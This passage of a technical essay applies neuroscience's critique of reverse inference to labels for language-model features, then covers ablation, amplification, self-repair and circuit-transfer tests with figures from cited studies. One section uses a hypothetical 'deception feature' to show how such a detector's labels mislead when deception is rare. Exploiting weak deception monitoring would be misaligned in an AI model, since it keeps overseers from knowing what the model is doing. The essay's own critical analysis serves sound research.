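A researcher can't change how selective a brain area is, but can raise the prior probability that the process is engaged by choosing the task well or collecting other evidence. Poldrack's example is a study of moral dilemmas that inferred emotion from brain activity. The participants also took longer to approve of harmful acts in the dilemmas meant to arouse emotion, as one would expect if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. These response times made the conclusion more credible than the scans alone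 could.

### Defences of reverse inference

Poldrack thought reverse inference could be useful for discovering hypotheses, and he later objected when reviewers began to write of a "reverse inference fallacy". Calzavarini and Cevolani build on this in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. They distinguish a weak form of reverse inference, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong form, which accepts the hypothesis as the best explanation available. Few people object to the weak form, but there is disagreement about when, if ever, the strong form is justified.

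Florian Hutzler proposed restricting reverse inference to a known task. A brain area may respond to many mental processes overall but to only one of them within a given experimental task. Suppose that, across all tasks, an area is active in 40 per cent of cases with a certain process and 30 per cent without it, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.3. If the first rate is still 40 per cent within one familiar task but the false-alarm rate is only 4 per cent, the Bayes factor there is 10.

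Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis but replied that researchers rarely use reverse inference that way. They usually turn to it when a task is new and they don't know what to expect. This objection is especially strong for overlapping features. A researcher may have carefully measured a feature's hit and false-alarm rates in task A, but the argument for shared computation also applies the feature's label in task B. Hutzler's defence covers both tasks only if someone has measured the rates in both.

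In 2014, the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed leaving out the prior probability of each process, which is often a guess. On this view, activity is evidence for one process over a rival if it is more probable under the first than under the second. But the conclusion is weaker, since evidence can favour language over a rival by 2.3 to 1 even when both are very unlikely.

The result also depends on which alternative is considered. If an area is active in 60 per cent of language tasks, 50 per cent of music tasks and 5 per cent of visual tasks, its activity favours language over vision by 12 to 1, but over music by only 1.2 to 1. A researcher who compared language only with vision would be far too confident that the activity indicated language processing. Machery's approach works well when a theory has already narrowed the possibilities to two, which is seldom the case when a feature is unexpectedly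 active in a second task.

### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate selective for pain?

A third approach is to estimate the rates from as many studies as possible. In 2011 Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced Neurosynth, which automatically collects words and the locations of brain activity from published papers. For any location and term, such as "pain", it estimates how often the location is active in papers that use the term and in papers that don't. It then applies Bayes' rule, with a default prior of 0.5 for every term.

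Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used Neurosynth to settle what one of the most disputed areas of the brain does. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies near the midline, above the fibres that join the two hemispheres. Studies of pain, working memory, conflicting responses and attention-grabbing events all report activity there. Lieberman and Eisenberger agreed that many processes activate the area, but when they worked backwards from activity to process, pain was almost the only process they could infer.

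They compared "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight points in the dACC. Activity was significantly associated with pain at seven of the points, with conflict at one, and with the other two terms at none. Most of their comparisons involved only these four terms, but they also searched the several hundred psychological terms in the database and found that "pain" had the highest score at six of the eight points.

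But their scores were z-scores, and Yarkoni (2015), in *Still not selective*, objected that these are the wrong measure. A z-score measures how confident we can be that a term and an area are associated at all, not how probable pain is when the area is active. With thousands of studies, even a weak association can have a very high z-score, just as a small difference in a feature's activity becomes statistically significant with enough prompts.

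The probabilities depend heavily on the prior. Only about 3.5 per cent of the studies in Neurosynth use the word "pain". With the default prior of 50 per cent, the probability of pain given activity in pain-related areas ranges from about 70 to 90 per cent. With a prior of 3.5 per cent, it is never much above 20 per cent anywhere in the brain, and in most of the dACC it is no higher than 10 per cent. The evidence is the same in both cases. For instance, a Bayes factor of 3 raises a prior of 50 per cent to 75 per cent, and a prior of 3.5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

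Yarkoni used the word frequencies in the database as priors and found that "motor", which about 18 per cent of studies use, was a much better guess than "pain" throughout the dACC, although the z-scores for "motor" there were mostly lower. Yarkoni did not claim that these priors were correct, because they reflect what researchers choose to study and write about, and pain may be far more common in life than in brain-imaging studies. But every reverse inference needs some prior, and a z-score can't replace it.

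In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), Wager, Atlas and colleagues checked the result by hand. They chose one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective for pain, and read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of it. Twelve per cent of the studies were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a later review, reports that 19 per cent were about attention, 12 per cent about emotion, 12 per cent about memory and 8 per cent about language.

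Lieberman and Eisenberger replied to Yarkoni's criticism that by "selective" they had meant that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other processes they considered, not that only pain activates it. This weaker claim could well be true. Twelve per cent is more than three times the share of studies that mention pain, although the comparison is rough because one figure counts topics and the other counts words. Activity in the dACC probably does make it more likely that a participant is in pain, but someone who concluded from it that the participant was in pain would usually be wrong.

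The distinction matters because the two researchers had earlier relied on the stronger conclusion. As Yarkoni points out, their 2003 study found activity in the dACC during social exclusion and inferred that social pain shares mechanisms with physical pain. This argument from overlap requires the area's activity to indicate pain in both situations. If the area is active in many kinds of tasks, its activity during exclusion is weak evidence of pain-related processing.

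### How features get their labels

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) cites Poldrack's argument as one of the lessons researchers studying AI models could take from brain imaging. The paper is mainly concerned with studies that find a component that affects behaviour but never specify what operation it performs. A feature label can make this gap hard to notice, because it gives a plausible name instead of describing the operation.

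Another language model usually writes the feature labels. A program runs a large collection of text through the model under study and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it selects the passages with the highest activations, often around twenty, and marks the tokens where the feature was active. The labelling model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. Researchers use this method because nobody could read examples for tens of thousands of features, and because it often produces sensible descriptions.

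However, the method doesn't test weak activations or missed cases, where the concept is present but the feature is inactive. A feature may be active on tens of thousands of passages, and the top twenty can be very different from the rest. Some pipelines include examples with weaker activations, which helps, but many published labels rely on the top examples alone. Missed cases can't appear among the top activations. For example, the feature for words starting with "s" that was inactive on "short" would have looked perfect from its top examples.

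In Poldrack's terms, the top examples provide no estimate of the hit rate, and they hide most of the false alarms.

### A deception feature

Suppose a feature is active on 90 per cent of deceptive texts and 5 per cent of other texts. It sounds like a good detector, and its Bayes factor of 18 is far higher than the one for Broca's area. If half of the texts are deceptive, then

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.50}{0.90 \times 0.50 + 0.05 \times 0.50} \approx 0.95$$

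If only one text in a hundred is deceptive, the same feature gives

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

In this second case, the feature activates on 9,000 deceptive texts and 49,500 non-deceptive texts in a collection of a million. If the deceptive texts tend to activate it more strongly, the top twenty may all be deceptive. A labelling model would then reasonably label the feature "deception", although 85 per cent of the texts that activate it are not deceptive.

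A higher threshold can make the inference more reliable. Suppose that counting only strong activations lowers the hit rate to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent. If one text in a hundred is deceptive, a text that strongly activates the feature then has an 86 per cent probability of being deceptive. The label "deception" would be fairly accurate for strong activations but quite inaccurate for activations in general. This creates a problem for studies that count any value above zero as active, as Hoang and colleagues did for copying and labelling. If such a study also takes its labels from the top examples, the labels are based on strong activations, but the overlap count includes weak ones too.

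### One label, two tasks

An overlap shows that two tasks share the named process only if the feature's label is right in both. Suppose the label is right for 80 per cent of the texts that activate the feature in each task. If one such text is drawn at random from each task, the chance that the label is right for both is only 64 per cent. There is also no reason to expect the label to be equally accurate in both tasks, because the prior and the false-alarm rate can each differ between them.

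Here is how the deception feature might do in three tasks, if its hit rate stays at 90 per cent:

| Task | Deceptive texts | False-alarm rate | Probability of deception if active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation game | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Customer emails | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Detective stories | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The prior probability of deception is low in the emails. The feature also has a high false-alarm rate on the detective stories, because passages in which nobody lies may still be full of suspicion, alibis and talk of lying. A researcher who had checked the label only on the negotiation game would not have found either problem. If we draw one text from the game and one from the emails, and the feature is active in both, the chance that both are deceptive is about 15 per cent.

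Researchers usually make a claim about a whole task, and for this the feature's overall firing rate is more useful than any single activation. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the share of a task's texts on which the feature is active, the share that are deceptive is

$$p = \frac{r - f}{h - f}$$

If a feature is active on 8 per cent of customer emails, that would suggest about 3.5 per cent are deceptive. But if polite sales language activates the feature often enough to make its false-alarm rate on emails 8 per cent, we could see the same 8 per cent activation rate even with no deceptive emails.

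A strict activity rule, such as requiring a feature to be active on at least 90 per cent of a task's prompts, removes some of this uncertainty. A feature with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would be very unlikely to reach 90 per cent unless almost every prompt contained deception. But the 5 per cent rate comes from ordinary text and may not apply to the task's prompts, which often share a template. If something in the template activates the feature, the false-alarm rate in that task could be close to 100 per cent.

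### Measuring the rates in a model

Brain imaging researchers have to estimate these rates from whatever experiments others have published. A researcher studying a language model can instead write or collect texts with and without deception from each task, run them through the model, and count how often the feature is active. With 400 honest texts, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about one percentage point. The most useful honest texts are those easily mistaken for deception, such as jokes, fiction, and factual articles about fraud. The prior is also easier to estimate for a model, as long as the researcher specifies which collection of text the claim is about.

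Measuring a feature's hit rate for deception requires deciding what counts as deception. A text may contain a lie, discuss lying, or lead the model to lie, and a feature can have a different hit rate for each. Only in the last case is deception a process in the model. A label based on passages that the model merely read is at best evidence about what those passages contained, so applying it to the model's own behaviour requires a further test.

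In the usual automated check on a label, a second model is given the label and a mix of texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. This catches labels that are plainly wrong, but it can easily overlook texts that fit the label and don't activate the feature. Suppose the deception feature is active on only half of all deceptive texts, and one text in a hundred is deceptive. Only about 1 in 190 of the texts on which the feature is inactive would then be deceptive. A random sample of 100 inactive texts will often contain no deceptive ones, so the label may still get a good score.

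Stricter tests have found labels less accurate than their scores suggest. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL were active on all and only the texts that fit the labels GPT-4 had written for them. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. In 2025 Bruno Puri and colleagues distinguished several ways a description can fail to match a feature, and found accurate descriptions harder to produce for SAE features than for MLP neurons.

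A good score may not depend on the model having learned anything. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that automated scoring rated the features about as interpretable as those of trained transformers. Even a random network preserves much of its input, so a label such as "legal terms" could correctly describe the input that activates a feature, even though the network has learned no process for the label to name.

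The label "reasoning" would also mislead for the features in Gemma 3 4B that mostly responded to particular words and phrases. Cammarata's audits of neurons are more encouraging, but their results depend on the threshold for weak activations. A label that passes such an audit may therefore still be wrong for a study that counts all activity.

Even an accurate label may not name what the feature does. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which requires only a reliable sign of a process, from functional reverse inference, which requires that the active area carry out the process. Doctors use haemoglobin A1C, a blood measure, as a sign of diabetes, but a medical marker like this may be an effect of a disorder and not a cause. Similarly, a feature could be active whenever a model deceives because it responds to the output of the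 parts that produce the deception. Removing the feature might then leave the deception unchanged, even if its hit rate were 100 per cent and its false-alarm rate zero in both tasks.

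## Whether the shared feature is used in both tasks

A feature can be active in two tasks and carry the same information in both without affecting the output in either. Later parts of the model read the residual stream *h* through weight matrices. If *Wv* = 0 for one such matrix *W* and some direction *v*, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so activity along *v* doesn't change that matrix's output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "behavioral null-space" for the changes that leave behaviour unaffected. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's activity and measure the effect on the output.

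### Zeroing and doubling a feature

Multiplying the activation of feature *i* by a factor α changes the SAE's reconstruction by

$$(\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, d_i$$

Ablation usually sets α to 0, which removes the feature's contribution, to test whether the output depends on the feature's normal activity. Amplification often sets α to 2, which doubles the contribution, to test whether more of that activity pushes the output further in the same direction.

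Doubling a feature's activation and setting it to zero change it by the same amount in opposite directions. If the feature promotes translation, we would expect doubling it to improve translations and zeroing it to make them worse. If both make translations worse, the feature does not simply promote translation, and the model may just perform badly when the feature moves away from its usual value.

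Either test can miss a feature that the model uses. Doubling the feature's activation does nothing if its influence is already at its maximum, and setting the activation to zero does little if other parts of the model offset the loss.

### Translation features in two Gemma models

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, looked for features that make the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B start translating. They began with 1,004 features that were active on at least 60 per cent of English-to-Chinese prompts. They found that frequent activity alone was not a good enough criterion, so they kept only the 45 whose effects on the residual stream pointed in nearly the same direction. Amplifying one of these, feature 2291 at layer 12, cut the share of unfaithful outputs from 19.15 to 10.42 per cent. Amplifying it also helped with translation into Japanese, Russian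 and Arabic, but the source text was always English.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested whether such features play the same role when the languages change. They ran the search separately in four settings, on the same model and on Gemma 3 4B:

| Translation | Language of the prompt | Features found, Gemma 2 | Features found, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | English | 42 | 45 |
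| Chinese to English | Chinese | 53 | 104 |
| Chinese to Japanese | Chinese | 83 | 206 |
| Chinese to Japanese | English | 59 | 65 |
| Found in all four settings | | 22 | 22 |

Each search used 98 sentences and covered three positions in the text, such as the name of the target language. For each position, it kept the 50 most active features among those that were active more than 60 per cent of the time and had a mean activation above 10. A second filter kept only features whose removal shifted the model's hidden state in almost the same direction every time. A feature had to pass in each setting separately, as in a valid conjunction test. The two models both had totals of 22 by coincidence.

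Nguyen and colleagues then took 862 other sentences and zeroed or doubled each of the 22 features at the last token of the prompt. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic metric that compares a translation with the source text and a human reference. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 scored between 63 and 68 points in the four settings, and Gemma 3 between 75 and 78.

### One feature out of 22

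In each model, Nguyen and colleagues identify one feature with the effects expected of a translation switch. The table gives the range of changes in COMET across the four settings for these two features and four others.

| Feature | Doubled | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, no. 5717 (the "switch") | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, no. 348 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 |
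| Gemma 3, layer 20, no. 2456 (the "switch") | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, no. 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |
| Gemma 3, layer 17, no. 1125 | −0.69 to +0.04 | −4.05 to −1.07 |
| Gemma 3, layer 18, no. 11066 | +0.58 to +0.95 | −1.95 to −0.46 |

The other 21 features in each model are a matched comparison group, because they passed the same filters in the same settings. If those filters were enough to find features that control translation, most of the 21 would have had the same effect as the switch. They also indicate how much COMET tends to move when someone changes a frequently active feature, without which a gain of two or three points would be hard to interpret. The match is imperfect because the features are at different layers and are active at different strengths, and doubling a strong feature makes a larger change than doubling a weak one.

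In Gemma 2, none of the other 21 features improved translation in all four settings when doubled, and most of their effects were small or changed sign between settings.

In Gemma 3, the difference between the switch and other features is more one of degree. Six other features, including 11066, also had the expected sign in all eight tests, but their effects were smaller overall. When the model translated from Chinese to Japanese with an English prompt, doubling 11066 helped slightly more than doubling the switch. Nguyen and colleagues also scored the translations with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with the reference. In their figures, doubling the switch lowers chrF++ in two of the four settings, while four other features have the expected sign throughout, although they report that only the switch has the expected pattern on this measure. Several features may therefore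 share this role. Nguyen and colleagues changed only one feature at a time, and acknowledge that the others might contribute jointly.

Picking the best of 22 features and reporting its effect in the same settings would tend to exaggerate that effect. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested doubling and zeroing the feature in 23 settings, 19 of them new, which added Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature raised the COMET score in every setting, by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and zeroing it always lowered the score. In Gemma 3, doubling improved the score significantly in 19 settings, and zeroing lowered it in 22. Neither change had a significant effect on Gemma 3's translation from Arabic to English with an Arabic prompt. Gemma 3 was already the better translator, so it had less room to improve.

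Changing the feature's activation seems to affect whether the model translates at all. Without intervention, 35.6 per cent of Gemma 2's English-to-Chinese outputs were not translations into Chinese. Some were English summaries or advice about the text. Doubling the activation reduced this share to 21.9 per cent, and zeroing it raised the share to 52.9 per cent. Doubling it made little difference to summarization or to finding names in text, but this is only weak evidence that the feature is specific to translation, because the model did very poorly on both tasks even without intervention.

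Nguyen and colleagues used the original study's code and thresholds to search the same model for English-to-Chinese translation features, but the 42 they found include neither of the two that Wu and colleagues single out. The search may have missed features that matter, or the original effects may not reproduce. Nguyen and colleagues tested the 20 features from that search that were not in all four lists, and doubling them improved COMET by at most 0.65 points.

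### Why zeroing alone misleads

Zeroing features may not be enough to identify a model's translation switch. In Gemma 3, zeroing feature 273 lowered the translation score by 16.7 points on average over the four settings, compared with 3.7 for feature 2456, so a researcher who only zeroed features would have chosen feature 273. But doubling it also made translations worse in every setting. This suggests that the feature is important for the model's general functioning, not just for translation. Zeroing it on tasks unrelated to translation would test this explanation. In Gemma 2, the same researcher would have chosen feature 348, although doubling that feature did even more harm.

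Feature 273 meets the third premise in a minimal sense, because the output depends on it in all four settings. The display in the example of the chess and weather programs would meet it too. Feature 1125 is harder to classify, because zeroing it does harm but doubling it does almost nothing. It could be a necessary part of translation that is already having its full effect. A feature could therefore meet the premise that the model uses it without showing the pattern expected of a switch.

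Zeroing can also cause harm unrelated to the loss of information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes a component's contribution, from "spoofing", which inserts a value that later parts of the model process as information. A spoofed value may make the model respond as it would to a different prompt, or put it in a state that never occurred in training.

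To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP block, this did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing the output and 33.0 per cent as much as using its average value. None of these constants carries information about the prompt, so the extra damage from zeroing or using the average must come from spoofing.

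A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, and the model uses it to decide whether to answer "true". The neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero moves it twice as far from neutral as an ordinary false statement does, so the intervention amounts to a strong signal for "false". It would harm the model's answers to true statements and might help with false ones. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put this on a scale. If *m* is the midpoint between a unit's activations on two contrasting prompts, and Δ is its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the current one, then setting it to *v* gives a dose of

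$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the contrast, and −1 replaces the unit's activity with its activity on the other prompt. In the example, zeroing the neuron on a true statement gives a dose of −2. A researcher who always sets the unit to zero doesn't control the dose, which usually differs from prompt to prompt.

When researchers replace a feature's activation with its average instead of zero (mean ablation), the result depends on which prompts they average over. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes only information that varies across those prompts. This matters particularly for features chosen because they are active on most prompts of a task. If a feature has an activation of about 20 on every translation prompt, replacing it with its average over translation prompts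 changes almost nothing, even if the model can't translate without it. Using the feature's average over ordinary text would be a better test.

Replacing activations with their average can do more damage than setting them to zero, and it did significantly more in the image-recognition networks that *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) examined. Most SAE features are inactive on most text, so zero is a natural value for them, but it may be unusual for a feature like 273 on the prompts where researchers zero it.

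### When other parts offset the loss

Ablation can also understate how much a part contributes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some later MLP layers that had suppressed the answer suppressed it less. As a result, the layers that contributed most directly to the answer were often not the ones whose removal did the most damage.

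*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example of this self-repair. Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but its size varied greatly between prompts. Part of it came from the rescaling step before the output. Removing a head can shrink the residual stream, and rescaling then magnifies everything that remains. In one case, zeroing a head that supported the correct token could raise that token's score.

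Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it mostly occurs because some components were already counteracting others. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the correct answer's score, and a later neuron subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 2. If we remove the first neuron, the second has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 2 rather than 3. The second neuron follows the same rule as before, even though it appears to compensate for the removal.

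The researchers tested this on four models that had to judge statements true or false. One or two neurons accounted for just over half of each model's ability to make these judgments. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured the response of 81 later units. In 68 of them, the response changed reliably with signal strength, and a straight line fitted to three strengths predicted the response at others fairly well. Of these, 52 opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. The evidence comes mostly from this one task, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of self-repair elsewhere.

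Self-repair can make a feature that contributes equally to two tasks look specific to one. Suppose a shared feature adds 3 to the correct answer's score in tasks A and B, but when it is ablated, later parts of the model make up for 0.5 of this in A and 2.5 in B. Ablation then lowers the score by 2.5 in A and by 0.5 in B. These drops correctly measure the feature's net effect on the output, but not its direct contribution, which is the same in both tasks. A small ablation effect in one task therefore does not establish that the model does not use the feature there.

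### Activity outside the normal range

Amplification has a different weakness, because it may produce activity that never occurs when the model reads ordinary text. Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions do this, and that even an SAE's reconstruction can differ noticeably from the activity it replaces. They note that some experiments multiply features by as much as 15. The unusual activity is often harmless, because it lies in directions that don't affect the output. But it can also activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use and still produce the expected answer, so that the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

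Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by adding such pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all of the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. The researchers could switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. This dependence was greatest when an algorithm searched for a direction that would change the model's answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81 and 100 per cent of successful interventions worked mainly through the added pathways, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. Common measures of how unusual the altered activity was did not reliably identify these cases.

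The problem seems to be much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In one experiment on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did, but the search in that experiment had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. This test can also miss unusual combinations of activations that are each normal on their own.

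Doubling one feature is a milder intervention than these searches. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the benefit usually peaked when they multiplied the switch by two or three, then levelled off or reversed. The harm from zeroing the same feature makes an artificial pathway less likely, because zeroing adds no activity. Comparing the doubled activation with the highest values the feature reaches on ordinary prompts would be a further check.

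### Features for concepts and features for functions

Hoang and colleagues found stronger evidence of use when they removed features in groups. Their four in-context tasks were copying, labelling, applying made-up rules and translating single words. For every task and all three types of SAE, removing all the features on a task's list reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of features with similar activity. The extra drop ranged from under 3 to over 75 percentage points. This is compatible with the weak effects of most individual translation features, because removing a group can reduce accuracy even when removing any one of its features has little effect. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the features that two tasks' lists share.

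None of the features listed for these four tasks was also listed for a fifth, in which the model had to recall which country a city is in. Hoang and colleagues take this as a sign that features for functions, such as copying, are distinct from features for concepts, such as France. However, they selected the two groups differently. Function features had to pass the 90 per cent activity rule, whereas country features came from a search for a small set that changes the model's answer when swapped between prompts. Swapping a feature that is equally active on both prompts changes nothing, so this search is unlikely to select features that are always active. The lists might therefore have had little in common even if the fifth task depended on some of the same features as the other four.

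The study also measured each feature's effect on the output. The researchers removed one feature at a time on up to 64 prompts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. To isolate its effect, they compared two runs that both used the SAE's reconstruction, one with the feature and one without it. They then checked whether the changes followed a consistent direction across prompts.

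Of 239 features selected for the in-context tasks, counting each task and SAE separately, only three had effects that pointed in one direction, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. The effects of most of the others were too scattered or irregular to fit any pattern. Of the 10,632 country features with enough data, 25 had effects in one direction, and about 19 per cent had some simpler structure involving one or a few directions.

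Removing a shared feature could reduce accuracy in two tasks while changing the scores of different tokens in each. Comparing accuracy wouldn't show this difference, because accuracy only measures how many answers are right. However, different effects on the output don't rule out a common function. A feature that helps the model copy a word from the prompt should raise the score of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another.

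## Whether the shared part does the same work

To check whether a part does the same work in two tasks, researchers use transfer tests, in which they take something they found in one task and use it in the other. They can transfer a list of parts, a direction, or recorded activity. Most studies transfer lists, although a list reveals the least about what the parts do.

### Attention heads reused in two tasks

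*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the name task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to answer "Matthew". In the colour task, it reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one object.

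To trace each circuit backwards from the answer, the researchers replaced one head's output with its output on an altered prompt, let the change reach only selected later parts of the model, and measured the effect on the answer. Of the 32 heads that belonged to at least one circuit, 25 belonged to both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. In both tasks, early heads detect the repeated word ("Robert" or "pencil"), and late "mover heads" copy a word from the prompt into the answer. Between these steps, "inhibition heads" in the name task steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while other heads in the colour task steer them towards the right colour.

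The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they don't help. They attend to right and wrong colours alike, and replacing their activity with activity from another prompt slightly improved the answers. Counting active heads would class them as shared, even though they help with only one of the tasks.

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with one head that lowers the score of any word it attends to. With both changes, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The gain alone proves little, because the intervention gave the model information about which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because they attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the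 right answer roughly tripled, as the researchers expected from the name task. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore seems to work the same way in both tasks.

This overlap did not persist in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. The lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the ten name-task heads in XL acted as mover heads in both tasks. The model therefore still had heads that could do the same work in both, even though it relied mainly on different ones.

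The model used some of the same mover heads for a third task, completing "The capital of France is". In this task the heads attend to "France" and promote "Paris", so the description "copies the word it attends to" no longer fits. The broader description "moves information from the word it attends to" does fit, but it would also fit many other heads.

### Running one task on another task's circuit

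The usual transfer test for circuits builds on the interchange intervention. Take the sentence pair "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which call for "are" and "is":

1. Run the model on the singular sentence and record its activity.
2. Run it on the plural sentence, but replace one part's activity with the recorded activity.
3. Check whether the model now favours "is".

If replacing the activity of one part makes the model switch from "are" to "is", that part carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural. To test a whole circuit, researchers keep the circuit's connections as they are and replace the activity on all other connections. If the model still favours "are", the circuit is faithful, meaning it preserves the model's behaviour on the task.

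To run task A on the circuit found for task B, they use A's sentences but keep only B's connections. Let *m* be the score of "are" minus the score of "is". The faithfulness score, averaged over many sentence pairs, is

$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_{\text{circuit }B} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

Suppose *m* is 4 on the plural sentence and −2 on the singular one. If the agreement circuit gives 3, its score is (3 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.83. If a circuit found for capital cities gives −1 on the same sentence, its score is 0.17. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the altered sentence.

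In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used this test to check whether overlap indicates shared mechanisms. They found circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each task on every other task's circuit. Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86 when they counted shared heads and MLP blocks. But the correlation came largely from pairs with very low overlap and low faithfulness, or very high overlap and high faithfulness, and overlap predicted faithfulness poorly for the pairs in between.

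The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" *gems*) and the circuit for matching a capital to its country overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. A symmetrical measure of overlap can't predict both results, because it has the same value in both directions. The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it work on other tasks.

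A circuit can also fail because it lacks a single crucial connection, which an overlap count weights the same as any other. Hanna and colleagues found that an older search method produced agreement circuits that didn't work at all until they included 1,000 connections. The other methods avoided this failure by including the connection from the input to the first MLP block.

### What a faithful circuit leaves open

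When task A runs on B's circuit, only the list of connections comes from B, and all the activity still comes from A's prompts. A high score shows that those connections are enough for A, but they might carry different information and perform different computations in B. The complete model would score 1 on every task, whether or not the tasks share any computation.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated the problem in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing addition with a task that asks which object is in a given box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found using an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. It shared 28 per cent of its connections with both original circuits, 15 per cent with only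 the addition circuit and 55 per cent with only the box circuit. Much of the new circuit was therefore a combination of two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its faithfulness scores.

The same study compared 136 pairs of variants of a single task, such as questions about the first and the eighth object in a list. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. Median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55). Rai and colleagues suggest that one-way transfer occurs either when one mechanism includes the other or when the two partly overlap.

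### Arithmetic and grammar

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) took the circuit for each of ten tasks and tested it on the other tasks, in five models. Each circuit contained the top 2.5 per cent of the model's connections. The table gives the faithfulness scores for five of the tasks in Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is the task it was tested on.

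| Circuit found for | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | First step of a sum | Head word of a phrase | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| First step of a sum | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Head word of a phrase | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

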